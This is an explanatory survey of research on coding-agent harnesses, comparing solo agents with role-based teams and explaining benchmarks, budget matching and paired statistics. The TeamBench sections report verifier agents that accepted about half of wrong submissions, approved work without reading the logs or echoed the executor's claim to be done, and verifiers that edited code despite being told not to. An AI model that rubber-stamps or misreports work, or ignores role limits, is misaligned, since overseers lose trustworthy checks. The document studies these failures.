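# Developer-built agent harnesses and the correctness of AI-written code

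## What is a coding harness, and how is its effect on correctness measured?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to search a repository (the folder of files that makes up a project), edit files and run commands, stopping when the job appears to be done. The model itself only takes in text and returns text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, context and instructions, runs its actions and controls when it stops. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) adds some less visible duties, such as setting which actions the model may take without asking a person.

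A common harness design splits the work among a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer, blocks code that fails a check, and switches to another model when the current one fails. Experiments are needed to show whether this produces more correct code than one agent running the same model, and they are easy to get wrong.

### A model in a loop

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines an agent harness as a system that has four things: a loop, tools that let the model perceive and change its surroundings, some management of the text the model sees, and at least one control that works even when the model ignores its instructions, such as a spending limit. It does not need to have several agents. Benchmark builders also use "harness" to mean an evaluation harness, which runs finished agents on a set of tasks and then grades them.

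The loop usually follows a pattern called ReAct, in which reasoning, action and observation alternate. On each turn, the harness sends the model the instructions, the task and the history so far. The model replies with reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request such as "open this file" or "run this command". The harness executes the request, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. The run ends when the model replies without a tool call or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, implements this loop in about 100 lines of Python, with a command line as its only tool. Its benchmark scores are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the scores come from different models and dates.

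A harness can be tiny and still matter a lot. The history grows with every turn, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran four models on 500 bug reports with and without code that trims or summarises old history. With a window of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), this code raised the share of solved tasks by 35.7 percentage points on average, because without it nearly four in five runs overflowed the window and ended. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.7 points.

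### One bug, two harnesses

In an invented example, a shop's billing code splits 10.00 euros among three customers, charges each 3.33 and loses a cent. Somebody files a bug report.

A solo agent plans, edits, tests and finishes the whole task alone. It might search the repository for the splitting function, read it, run a three-way split and get a total of 9.99 instead of 10.00. It changes the function so that the first customer pays the leftover cent, then runs the project's existing tests. An invoice test now fails because the change broke something that used to work, which is called a regression. The agent adjusts its edit and runs the tests again. Then it writes a short summary with no tool call, and the harness stops. Every search result and failed attempt stays in one history, all of which the agent can use until the harness trims it.

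In a pipeline, the harness first gives the report to a planner. "Planner" is a role, which is a job the harness assigns to an agent. Some harnesses set a role only through the prompt, while others also enforce it through permissions. An agent that is only told not to edit can still edit. Barbaste and colleagues found that the tool OpenCode, by contrast, lets its planning agent edit only plan files.

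The planner reads the code and writes a plan in prose. The coder turns the plan into a diff, the list of changed lines. The tester writes test cases, runs them against the new code and produces a report. If any tests fail, the report goes back to the coder, which tries again until the tests pass or the budget runs out. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as typical. In the billing example, a reviewer then checks the diff against the original report and either approves it or returns comments.

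The tester's report is a verification gate here, a check that work must pass before the harness accepts it or moves on. A gate makes a false accept when it passes wrong code and a false reject when it blocks correct code. Whether the gate is worth using depends on how often it makes each error. The source of the verdict also matters a lot. An outside check is one whose verdict comes from neither the agent that wrote the code nor tests that agent wrote. The shop's old test suite and a type checker would both count.

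"Fallback" can mean either failover or escalation. Failover keeps the work going when the company that serves the coder's model returns an error or limits the rate of requests. The harness sends the same request, with the same history, to another provider or model. OpenClaw, one of the tools that Barbaste and colleagues examined, records the last access key that worked and temporarily stops using one that fails. Escalation happens when the service is working but the coder's code still fails the tests, for example after a third diff. The harness may then pass the plan, the diff and the failing test report to another, usually stronger, model in the hope that it will write better code.

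The agents in such a pipeline are often subagents, which another agent starts with their own context window and a delegated task. A subagent typically returns very little to its parent. In OpenCode, the parent receives only the final message. This keeps the parent's history short, but what the planner found in twenty files reaches the coder only if the plan mentions it. For example, the planner might find that refunds are negative amounts but write only "give leftover cents to the first payers". The coder then writes a loop that handles positive remainders but gets refunds wrong. If the tester works from the same plan, its tests contain no refund either, and the wrong code passes the gate. Lyu and colleagues traced most of the failures they analysed in three multi-agent systems to this handover, where plans left out detail and coders misread what remained.

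### From imitation software companies to built-in subagents

Much of this design dates from 2023, when research groups copied the organisation of a software firm. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) split the work into design, coding and testing phases. In each subtask, one agent gave instructions and another carried them out, and only the solution they agreed on went on to the next phase. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) had agents communicate through documents instead of chat. A product manager agent wrote requirements, an architect turned them into file lists and interface definitions, a project manager distributed the tasks, engineers wrote the code and a quality engineer wrote tests. Letting the engineer run its code and retry up to three times added 5.4 points on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises.

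*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of agents to three. A programmer wrote the code, and a test designer wrote the tests without seeing it, because tests that a model writes straight after its own code tend to share the code's mistakes. The third agent was just a Python script that ran the code against the tests. With GPT-4, this system solved 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, using 56.9 thousand tokens against MetaGPT's 138.2 thousand. GPT-4 answering directly solved 67.6%. How much of that 29-point gap came from the roles is unclear, because GPT-4 answering directly neither ran its code nor tried again. GPT-Engineer, the single-agent system that ChatDev was compared with, was also limited to reasoning in one step.

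A solo agent today routinely runs its code and tries again, and the tool around it often adds subagents or automatic checks. Nine of the eleven tools in the source-code study support subagents. Claude Code ships with agents for exploring a codebase, planning and running tests. Aider, which has no subagents, feeds style errors and failed tests back to the model up to three times by default. Hermes prevents the model from ending a turn after changing code unless there is fresh evidence that the model checked it.

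Since 2023, the baseline has therefore become a tool that already plans, tests and delegates, and experiments now have to isolate the effect of what developers add to it. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) separates the harness that a tool's builder puts inside it from the outer harness that a developer adds for a particular project. The outer harness consists of guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which observe the result and prompt corrections. Some sensors, such as tests and type checkers, are deterministic, while others, such as review agents, rely on a model's judgement. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) limits the agent harness to a single run, which lasts from the dispatch of a task to its final status and includes any subagents started and finished on the way. It places machinery that coordinates several runs, or carries state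 from one run to the next, in a further layer on top.

### What a pass rate measures

Experiments mostly define correctness through hidden tests, which the agent never sees and which researchers run on the finished code. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a system solves in one attempt, where solving means passing every hidden test. Three benchmarks recur:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, which software engineers screened for quality.
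- Terminal-Bench sets end-to-end jobs on a command line, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Each task, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it, has an instruction, a sealed software environment, a test suite and a reference solution.
- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so that evaluators can pick problems newer than a model's training data. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, grade each one on about 17 tests.

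SWE-bench Verified grades a fix with tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and with regression tests that passed before and must still pass. In the billing example, the first set might check that 10.00 split three ways still adds up to 10.00, and the second that invoices still print. If neither set includes a refund, the coder who broke refunds still passes. Weak tests like these are a known problem. Jain and colleagues note that some models' scores fell by up to 8% when other researchers added tests to HumanEval.

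Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentions, and others checked for features that were not requested. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory, and it has stopped reporting the score.

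Researchers still use the benchmark to compare harnesses, with some justification. Two systems running the same model have the same memorised fixes and face the same unfair tests. But tasks that both solve from memory, or that neither can pass, cannot show a difference between the harnesses, so fewer than 500 tasks are useful for the comparison. The Terminal-Bench (2026) team also had to repair its benchmark, fixing 28 of 89 tasks for version 2.1, including one whose instructions asked for a different database language from the one its tests expected. The repairs raised the score of Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 by 12.1 points, more than a new harness would usually add.

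Even sound tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to specify. A fix can pass them without doing what the person who filed the bug report intended, or it can pass but be so tangled that the next programmer has to rewrite it. Qian and colleagues pointed out that writing tests for whole applications is often impractical, so they scored ChatDev's programs on proxies, such as whether the software compiled and ran and whether it was free of placeholder code.

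### What a fair comparison needs

An agent's score depends on both its model and its harness. The leading entry on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, from September 2026, is GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex CLI, at 87.4%. Comparing that score with another model's score in another tool doesn't show how much either harness contributed. Measuring a harness's effect requires running the same model on the same tasks in each harness. Even then, the result may hold only for that model. Fan and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.5 did best in one harness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

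Four agents use more computation than one, and extra computation can raise scores even if giving the agents separate roles doesn't help. Matching budgets controls for this by giving both systems about the same number of tokens, amount of money or number of attempts. *CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a multi-agent system for generating whole repositories that used a median of 30 node-hours of computing per attempt, about four times as much as an earlier system called CodeS. Given the same computing time, a single agent passed 45.80% of the counted tests and CodeTeam passed 48.25%. This 2.45-point lead was smaller than CodeTeam's lead over baselines on their ordinary budgets, and no system fully completed any task. Outside coding, matching budgets can remove the advantage entirely. *PACE* (2026) reviews several such audits, including one in which a single agent equalled or beat a group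 of debating agents on reasoning problems when both had the same number of thinking tokens, and others in which the group's advantage only shrank.

Matching is difficult in practice. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts all the text that any agent in the system generates, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents, and enforces a ceiling during the run. An earlier study matched the maximum number of iterations, but its single agent averaged 7.2 turns while its centrally coordinated team averaged 27.7. A tight time limit can also skew results, because a pipeline that runs its agents one after another is slower, and running out of time would be recorded as incorrect code. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours per task, and frontier models rarely or never run out of time.

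With model, tasks and budget settled, what remains is luck. Because both systems attempt the same tasks, the comparison can be paired, task by task, which is much more informative than comparing two totals. Suppose that on 100 tasks a solo agent solves 60 and a pipeline solves 66. Those totals are compatible with very different results:

| | Both solve | Only the solo agent solves | Only the pipeline solves | Neither solves | p-value |
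|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 60 | 0 | 6 | 34 | 0.03 |
| Case B | 55 | 5 | 11 | 29 | 0.21 |

The McNemar test ignores tasks on which the two systems agree, since these favour neither system. If the harness made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either system, like a coin toss. In case A, all six disagreements favour the pipeline. The chance of all six favouring the same system, whichever it is, would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. In case B, the split is 11 to 5, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 21% of the time. The six-point lead is therefore decent evidence in case A but weak evidence in case B.

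The same arithmetic shows why the number of tasks matters. Fan and colleagues replaced the tool set of their largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, with a bare command line. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose by 3.6 points, a significant difference under the McNemar test. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, it rose by 5.6 points, from 40 solved tasks to 45, which was not significant. A gain of five tasks could not have been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, because even if the two versions had differed on only five tasks, all in favour of the command line, the p-value would have been 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625.

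Running each task only once adds noise, because the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If either harness solves a task half the time, the two will disagree on it half the time, whichever harness is better. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and some variation persisted even at the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. Many published gains from new harness designs are no larger than that. Repeating the runs and comparing each task's average success under the two harnesses reduces the noise, but the number of runs needed rises steeply as the effect shrinks. According to the power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results*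 (2026), detecting a gain of two points takes about 9 runs per task and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36, which on SWE-bench Verified means 18,000 attempts.

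## Do agents in separate roles solve more tasks than one agent?

In most current experiments, a team of agents solves about as many tasks as a single agent running the same model, and the team usually costs more, sometimes several times more. There are exceptions, including some evidence that teams help on hard tasks. That would matter a lot to anyone designing a harness, but the evidence is weaker than it looks.

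### Roles that the operating system enforces

Roles that exist only in a prompt are hard to study. If the "verifier" can edit files, it may fix the coder's work itself, and we then learn little about verifying from the team's score. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) prevented this by running each role in its own container, a sealed environment in which the operating system controls which files a program can open.

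The planner reads the full requirements but cannot see the code or run anything. The executor (the coder) edits files and runs commands, but it sees only a short brief and whatever the planner sends. The verifier reads the requirements, the finished code and the executor's test logs. It cannot edit or run the code, but it can send the executor feedback, and it writes a pass or fail verdict at the end.

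The benchmark has 851 task templates, 650 of them adapted from bug reports in open-source projects. Another 161 are written so that some critical constraints appear only in the full requirements, which forces the planner to pass them on. A script grades each task with a list of checks. The partial score is the share of checks that the code passes, and a task counts as solved only if the code passes all of them. Kim and colleagues compared five conditions:

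| Condition | Agents | Who reads the full requirements | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One | The solo agent | The solo agent |
| Restricted | One | Nobody | Nobody |
| Full team | Planner, executor, verifier | Planner and verifier | Verifier |
| No plan | Executor, verifier | Verifier | Verifier |
| No evaluation | Planner, executor | Planner | Nobody |

Their main experiment ran all five on 155 tasks, with the model Gemini-3 Flash in every role. The full team's average partial score was 0.5 points higher than the solo agent's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The team did better on 68 of the 155 tasks.

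Results varied widely between tasks. One task was to fix a broken build for a project in several programming languages, and only the requirements specified the correct file layout. The restricted agent guessed wrong and scored 0.10. The solo agent could read the requirements but spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the build and scored 0.45. The team scored 1.00 because the planner picked out the layout instruction and the executor followed it. Another task was to fix a real bug in Django, a Python web framework. A planner and an executor scored 0.33 on it. Adding a verifier lowered the score to 0.25, the same as the solo agent's, because the verifier asked for an extra safeguard and the executor broke one of the original tests while adding it.

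### Do teams help on hard tasks?

Kim and colleagues divided the 155 tasks into five groups of 31 by the solo agent's score. In the lowest group, where the solo agent scored between 0 and 0.22, the team scored 15.7 points higher than the solo agent (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 25.7). The team scored 8.8 points higher in the second group and 6.8 to 10.1 points lower in each of the upper three. The researchers conclude that a team helps when a single agent lacks the structure to make progress, and that the verifier's interventions spoil work that was already nearly right.

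This comparison is flawed because it uses the same solo scores to sort the tasks and as the baseline. The paper describes no separate solo run for the sorting. An agent's score on a task is partly luck, so the lowest group includes tasks on which the solo agent was unlucky as well as tasks that are hard. Any second attempt will tend to score higher on the unlucky tasks and lower on tasks where the solo agent got lucky, an effect called regression to the mean.

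Suppose, as an extreme case, that a solo agent and a team each have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. If the solo agent solves 50, the team will solve about 25 of those and about 25 of the 50 that the solo agent failed. If tasks are then labeled "hard" when the solo agent failed them and "easy" when it solved them, the team looks about 50 percentage points better on "hard" tasks and about 50 points worse on "easy" ones, even though the two systems are equally good and the tasks equally hard.

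Real tasks do differ in difficulty, so the effect is weaker in practice. A rough calculation shows how much luck it would take to produce the TeamBench pattern. If the team were no more than a second solo run, with the same average and spread of scores, its expected gain on a task would be:

expected gain = (1 − r) × (average score − solo score)

Here r is the correlation between the scores of two runs across tasks. At the midpoints of the ranges, the solo agent scored about 0.11 in the lowest group and 0.95 in the highest, a difference of 84 points. The team's gain falls by 24.7 points between these groups. Dividing 24.7 by 84 gives a 1 − r of about 0.29, so r is about 0.71. If two solo runs correlate at around 0.7, luck alone would produce a fall of this size in the team's gain.

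A correlation of 0.7 is quite plausible. In a separate TeamBench experiment with 27 different teams, 28.9% of the team-task combinations switched between pass and fail across three seeds. (The seeds also change details of the task, so not all of that is luck.)

Regression to the mean doesn't fit the results perfectly. It predicts losses that grow with the solo score, but the team lost a similar amount in all three upper groups, so there may also be a real effect. A simple check would be to run the solo agent twice, sort the tasks by their scores in the first run, and measure the team's gain against the second.

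The same flaw affects a test of why teams might help. If the planner helps by passing on the requirements, teams should gain most where a lone agent's score drops most without them. Kim and colleagues found the opposite across 472 pairs of model and task. The solo agent's lead over the restricted agent correlated at −0.45 with the team's lead over the solo agent. But both leads are calculated from the same solo score, so a lucky solo run raises the first and lowers the second. Some negative correlation would therefore appear whatever the planner did.

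Comparing whole models is less exposed to luck, because each score averages over many tasks. Kim and colleagues ran 13 models on 90 tasks, and here too the models with low solo scores gained the most. The table shows the percentage of tasks that eight of them solved:

| Model | Solo | Restricted | No evaluation | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 28.9 |
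| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 27.8 | 22.2 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.8 | 25.6 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 13.3 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 25.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 31.1 | 1.1 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 35.6 | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 27.8 | 6.7 | 27.8 |

Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points from the team, but surprisingly it gained the same 20 points as one agent that could not read the full requirements (the restricted column). Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did better as one restricted agent than as a team. So these models didn't need a team to improve on their solo scores. Reading the full requirements should not more than halve the number of tasks an agent solves, so something in the solo set-up probably held these models back, though this is only a guess. For Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the test, the team's advantage was 34 solved tasks to 32.

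### What the planner and the verifier contribute

In the 155-task experiment, adding a planner to the executor and verifier raised the average partial score by 2.4 points. Removing the verifier from this full team raised it by 5.5 points. Since the full team was 0.5 points ahead of the solo agent, the planner and executor alone must have been about 6 points ahead, the best result for separate roles in this experiment.

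Gemini-3 Flash's gain from removing the verifier may not extend to every model. On the 90 tasks, removing it also helped GPT-5.4, but Opus 4.7 dropped from 37.8% to 33.3%, and Haiku 4.5 dropped from 28.9% to 1.1%, or one solved task. Haiku 4.5's drop is so large that it looks more like a technical fault than an effect of losing the verifier.

Verifiers often failed to catch wrong submissions. Kim and colleagues compared 1,083 verifier verdicts with the grading script's results. The verifiers accepted 384 of 778 wrong submissions (49.4%) and rejected 20 of 305 correct ones (6.6%). The share of wrong submissions accepted was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini-3 Flash.

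Another 942 runs ended without a valid verdict, for reasons such as timeouts and harness errors. Counting all of these as wrong code that the verifier blocked lowers the false-accept rate to 22.3% (384 of 1,720). This figure is conservative, but the verifiers never judged the code from those runs. On a subset of tasks whose grading scripts passed an audit, the rate was 38.7%.

All these rates are for verifiers that cannot run the code and have to rely on reading and on the executor's logs. Often they did not do even that. Some approved the work without looking at the logs, and others repeated the executor's claim to have finished. People in the same position did no better in a small pilot. All 11 human teams certified their work as complete, though on average it passed only 60% of the checks.

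The planner's problem was passing its information to the executor. Kim and colleagues listed the critical terms in the requirements of 15 tasks and tracked them through 792 runs. On average, the planner's messages contained 79% of these terms, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their output. The gap overstates the loss, because an executor can obey a constraint without typing the words. The result is still consistent with the handover failures that Lyu and colleagues traced in other multi-agent systems.

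Kim and colleagues found that enforcing roles through permissions made no significant difference to the share of runs that teams solved. Across 25 tasks and three model families, teams with enforced roles solved 40.5% of their runs, while teams whose roles existed only in the prompt, with shared tools and history, solved 42.7%. Enforcement did reduce verifiers' attempts to edit the code, from 256 when only the prompt prohibited it to 72 when permissions prevented it. A developer who wants to rely on the reviewer's verdict therefore has a reason to enforce the role, but these results give no reason to expect that enforcement will increase the number of tasks solved.

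### Different models in different roles

If planning, coding and verifying need different abilities, the best team might combine several models. Kim and colleagues tested all 27 ways to assign Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini to these three roles, and ran each team three times on each of 25 tasks.

The top team, with Gemini as planner and Haiku in the other two roles, solved 26.7% of its runs for $20.52 in total. Haiku in all three roles solved 22.7% for $39.58. The difference in accuracy is three runs out of 75, and the teams' rankings barely correlated from one repetition to the next, so there is much stronger evidence for the saving than for the gain in accuracy. GPT-5.4 Mini in all three roles solved 18.7% for $2.09.

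On average, teams with Haiku as executor scored about 3 points higher than teams with other executors, and the choice of planner made no clear difference. The experiment included only teams, so it cannot show whether a mixed team beats its best member working alone.

### When more than the number of agents differs

Developers usually choose between finished frameworks rather than between two versions of one harness, and among finished frameworks, those with a single agent have done better. Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks*, ran seven frameworks with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and a limit of 100 steps per task.

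The tasks were writing 1,200 small applications, finding vulnerabilities in 115 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and fixing the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. Only the bug fixes were checked with hidden tests. A script graded the applications by multiplying scores for completeness, whether the program ran and how closely the code matched the description.

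| Framework | Agents | Application quality (0 to 1) | Vulnerabilities found | Bugs fixed | Cost of the bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOrchestra | Several | 0.36 | 44% | 3% | $64.05 |
| OWL | Several | 0.36 | 57% | 10% | $2.49 |
| GPTswarm | One | 0.45 | 78% | 5% | $2.13 |
| OpenHands | One | 0.47 | 59% | 49% | $54.48 |
| Trae | One | 0.40 | 62% | 51% | $15.53 |
| SWE-agent | One | 0.39 | 76% | 53% | $42.16 |
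| SE-Agent, first round | One | 0.46 | 72% | 47% | $27.78 |

AgentOrchestra spent about $6.40 per fixed bug, while SWE-agent spent about 27 cents. Yin and colleagues blame coordination, saying that the planning agent receives more messages than it can handle and that agents pass on each other's mistakes. In AgentOrchestra, the planning agent used about two thirds of all tokens.

A simpler explanation for the bug-fixing column, which Yin and colleagues also give, is that AgentOrchestra and OWL lacked a tool for producing patches, the files of changed lines that the benchmark requires. Their patches were often malformed. GPTswarm, a single agent, also lacked such a tool and fixed only 5% of the bugs, though it was also limited to about three steps per task. The four frameworks with proper editing tools fixed around half. The column therefore mostly reflects whether a harness could produce a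 valid patch, not whether teamwork helps.

The single-agent frameworks also lead in the other two columns, which don't depend on patches, but by much less. OWL found almost as many vulnerabilities as OpenHands. The comparison has two multi-agent frameworks and five others, each with different tools, prompts and workflows, so the number of agents is only one possible cause of the gaps.

A team's higher score can also come from its tools. TeamBench includes five extra tasks in which the planner runs an analysis program, such as a security scanner, and passes on what it finds. Full teams scored 60.6% on these tasks, teams without the analysis 44.9% and solo agents 36.7%. Much of the full teams' advantage over solo agents seems to come from the program's output, which a developer could also give to a solo agent.

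Adding roles one at a time to the same coder isolates each role's effect more cleanly. Ashrafi (2026) did this in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using HumanEval and two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. An analyst wrote a plan for the coder. A tester read the code without running it and could ask for up to three revisions. A debugger ran the code on a few visible tests and, if any failed, had the coder rewrite it.

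Across six combinations of these roles, pass@1 ranged from 84% to 92%. The coder with a debugger and the coder with both an analyst and a debugger tied for best under both models, and neither set-up included the tester. The differences are modest, and identical set-ups had scored up to 7 points higher or lower in Ashrafi's earlier study, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. The results do suggest that running the code helps more than asking another agent to assess it.

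Ashrafi mainly studied how complicated the code was. Three set-ups (the coder with an analyst, with an analyst and a tester, and with all three roles) produced 53% to 60% more lines than the other three, with more branches, but solved no more tasks. When asked for code to find the largest number in a list, GPT-4o-mini passed with two lines in the simple set-ups and with ten, including type checks and an explicit loop, in the elaborate ones.

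GPT-4o's typical solution was also shorter with the debugger, at 5 lines compared with 8 for the analyst and coder alone. Ashrafi credits the debugger with simplifying the code, but some other difference between the two pipelines is probably responsible. The debugger acts only when a visible test fails, and the code was simpler even on tasks that every set-up solved, where the debugger would seldom have had anything to repair.

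### What a solo agent can do with the same budget

None of these experiments gave the solo agent as much compute as the team. Kim and colleagues came closest on a set of 28 tasks, where they had the solo agent work in two phases, first understanding the requirements and then writing the code. This agent scored 0.698, against 0.704 for the ordinary solo agent and 0.754 for the team of three agents.

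Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did control the budget, though they tested questions that require combining several facts about the world, not coding tasks. They gave the solo agent and each team the same cap on total thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers.

They start from a theoretical argument. Call the correct answer Y, everything the solo agent can see C, and the messages that one team member passes to the next M. The messages are made from C, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than C does:

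I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The lowest error rate achievable from C is also no higher than the lowest achievable from the messages M, because anyone with C could write the messages and then use the same procedure to find the answer. The plan that left out refunds in the billing example is a case of this.

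The theorem assumes an ideal reader. Real models miss things in long texts, so a good summary can be more useful to them than the original. A coding agent can also recover lost facts by opening the repository, though this means the files are read twice. The theorem gives a reason to expect solo agents to do well on equal budgets, but whether they do has to be tested.

Mostly they did. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, accuracy in percent was:

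| Thinking tokens | Solo | Planner and workers in sequence | Debate | Independent attempts and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela discount the first row because models given 100 tokens barely reason. From 1,000 tokens on, the single agent has the highest average, though debate almost matches it by 10,000. Token use was not matched exactly, because they capped the number of tokens but did not fix how many were used, and they could count thinking tokens only approximately for the Gemini models.

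The researchers also damaged the text that the agents had to work from. With one model and 1,000 tokens, the sequential team overtook the solo agent once 70% of the words were replaced with random ones, and also once 70% were masked. The solo agent kept its lead when the researchers deleted words or added irrelevant sentences. A long coding session fills up with outdated file contents and failed attempts, which might have a similar effect to corrupted text. If so, teams would have an advantage on long jobs, but these experiments do not test that.

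The closest equivalent for code is CodeTeam's small lead over a single agent with the same computing time when generating whole repositories. These two results, one on reasoning and one on code, differ slightly, but together they are compatible with roles giving a small benefit on large projects and none elsewhere.

Another approach is to let the set-ups use different amounts of computation and measure what the extra computation achieves. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy, energy use and running time of four set-ups: a direct question to the model, one agent, two agents and four agents. It tested six small open-weight models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, on five tasks: writing code, spotting poorly structured code, detecting vulnerabilities, and two kinds of log processing.

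Four agents used 6.36 times as much energy and took 6.07 times as long as a direct question. On HumanEval, the four set-ups averaged between 94.2% and 96.8%, which left little room for improvement. The direct question scored highest, but the set-up had no significant effect. Four agents came first only in vulnerability detection, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed vulnerabilities and false alarms) of 55.4%, against 49.7% for the direct question. That difference was not significant either, and two agents scored only 35.6%. By comparison, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on one of the log tasks from 3.4% to 54.3%.

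Astekin and colleagues then found 66 Pareto-optimal configurations, meaning those that no other configuration beats on one measure without being worse on another. Of these, 36 were direct questions, 23 were single agents, and only one used four agents. This count somewhat exaggerates the case against teams, because a configuration that uses very little energy and time can be Pareto-optimal however inaccurate it is. Energy and time were also so closely correlated that low resource use effectively counted twice. But if teams had often been clearly more accurate, they would have appeared among the 66 as well, and they almost never did.

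### Spending the money on more attempts

A developer who can afford a team can also afford to run a solo agent several times and keep the best result. This is the natural rival to a team, and on paper it is a strong one. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that fixes the billing bug 40% of the time has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of fixing it at least once in three attempts. No team in the experiments above came close to that gain of 38 percentage points.

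Researchers do not know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts. If c out of n attempts are correct, the standard estimate is the chance that k attempts drawn from those n include a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 4 of 10 attempts are correct and k = 3, there are 20 ways to draw three wrong attempts and 120 ways to draw any three, so the estimate is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. Putting 4/10 into the first formula would give 78%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

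Repeated attempts help more when an agent's failures vary from one attempt to the next than when it always fails the same tasks, and a pass@1 score can't distinguish these cases. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving each task in a benchmark on any attempt, three attempts raise the share of tasks with a correct solution to 78%. That share stays at 40% for an agent that always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the rest.

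The attempts must also differ from each other. Ashrafi set the models to be as repeatable as possible, and GPT-4o-mini wrote exactly the same code in all three simple set-ups on 74% of tasks. Tran and Kiela increased the randomness for their independent attempts so that the attempts would differ.

The bigger catch is that pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, while a developer can merge only one. Something has to choose, and in real use the hidden tests are not available to do it. Suppose that the selector is a gate that accepts or rejects each attempt, and that the harness picks at random among the accepted ones, or among all of them if the gate rejects everything. For the agent with a 40% chance per attempt, the probability of ending up with correct code would be:

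| Selector | Three attempts | Very many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40% | 40% |
| Gate with TeamBench's average error rates (49.4% false accepts, 6.6% false rejects) | 54% | 56% |
| Gate with 5% false accepts and 6.6% false rejects | 74% | 93% |
| Perfect gate | 78% | 100% |

With a gate as lax as the TeamBench verifiers, the first three attempts bring nearly all the possible benefit, while with a strict gate further attempts keep helping. The calculation assumes that the gate's errors are independent, which is optimistic, because a gate that accepts a wrong fix once will accept the same fix again.

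Splitting a token budget among several attempts only makes sense once each share is large enough for a proper attempt. Tran and Kiela's last column shows that when several attempts shared 1,000 thinking tokens and a judge picked the winner, accuracy was 8.5 points lower than with one uninterrupted attempt. At 10,000 tokens the gap had nearly closed, and repeated attempts gave the best result of all for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of the two question sets.

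When agents work on repositories, the selector can use outside checks. Trae, one of the frameworks that Yin and colleagues tested, is designed to write several candidate patches, discard duplicates and run the project's regression tests on the rest. A selector agent that can read the repository then ranks the remaining patches, and a vote determines the final choice. The released code leaves out part of this design, so Trae's 51% on SWE-bench Lite is not a fair test of it.

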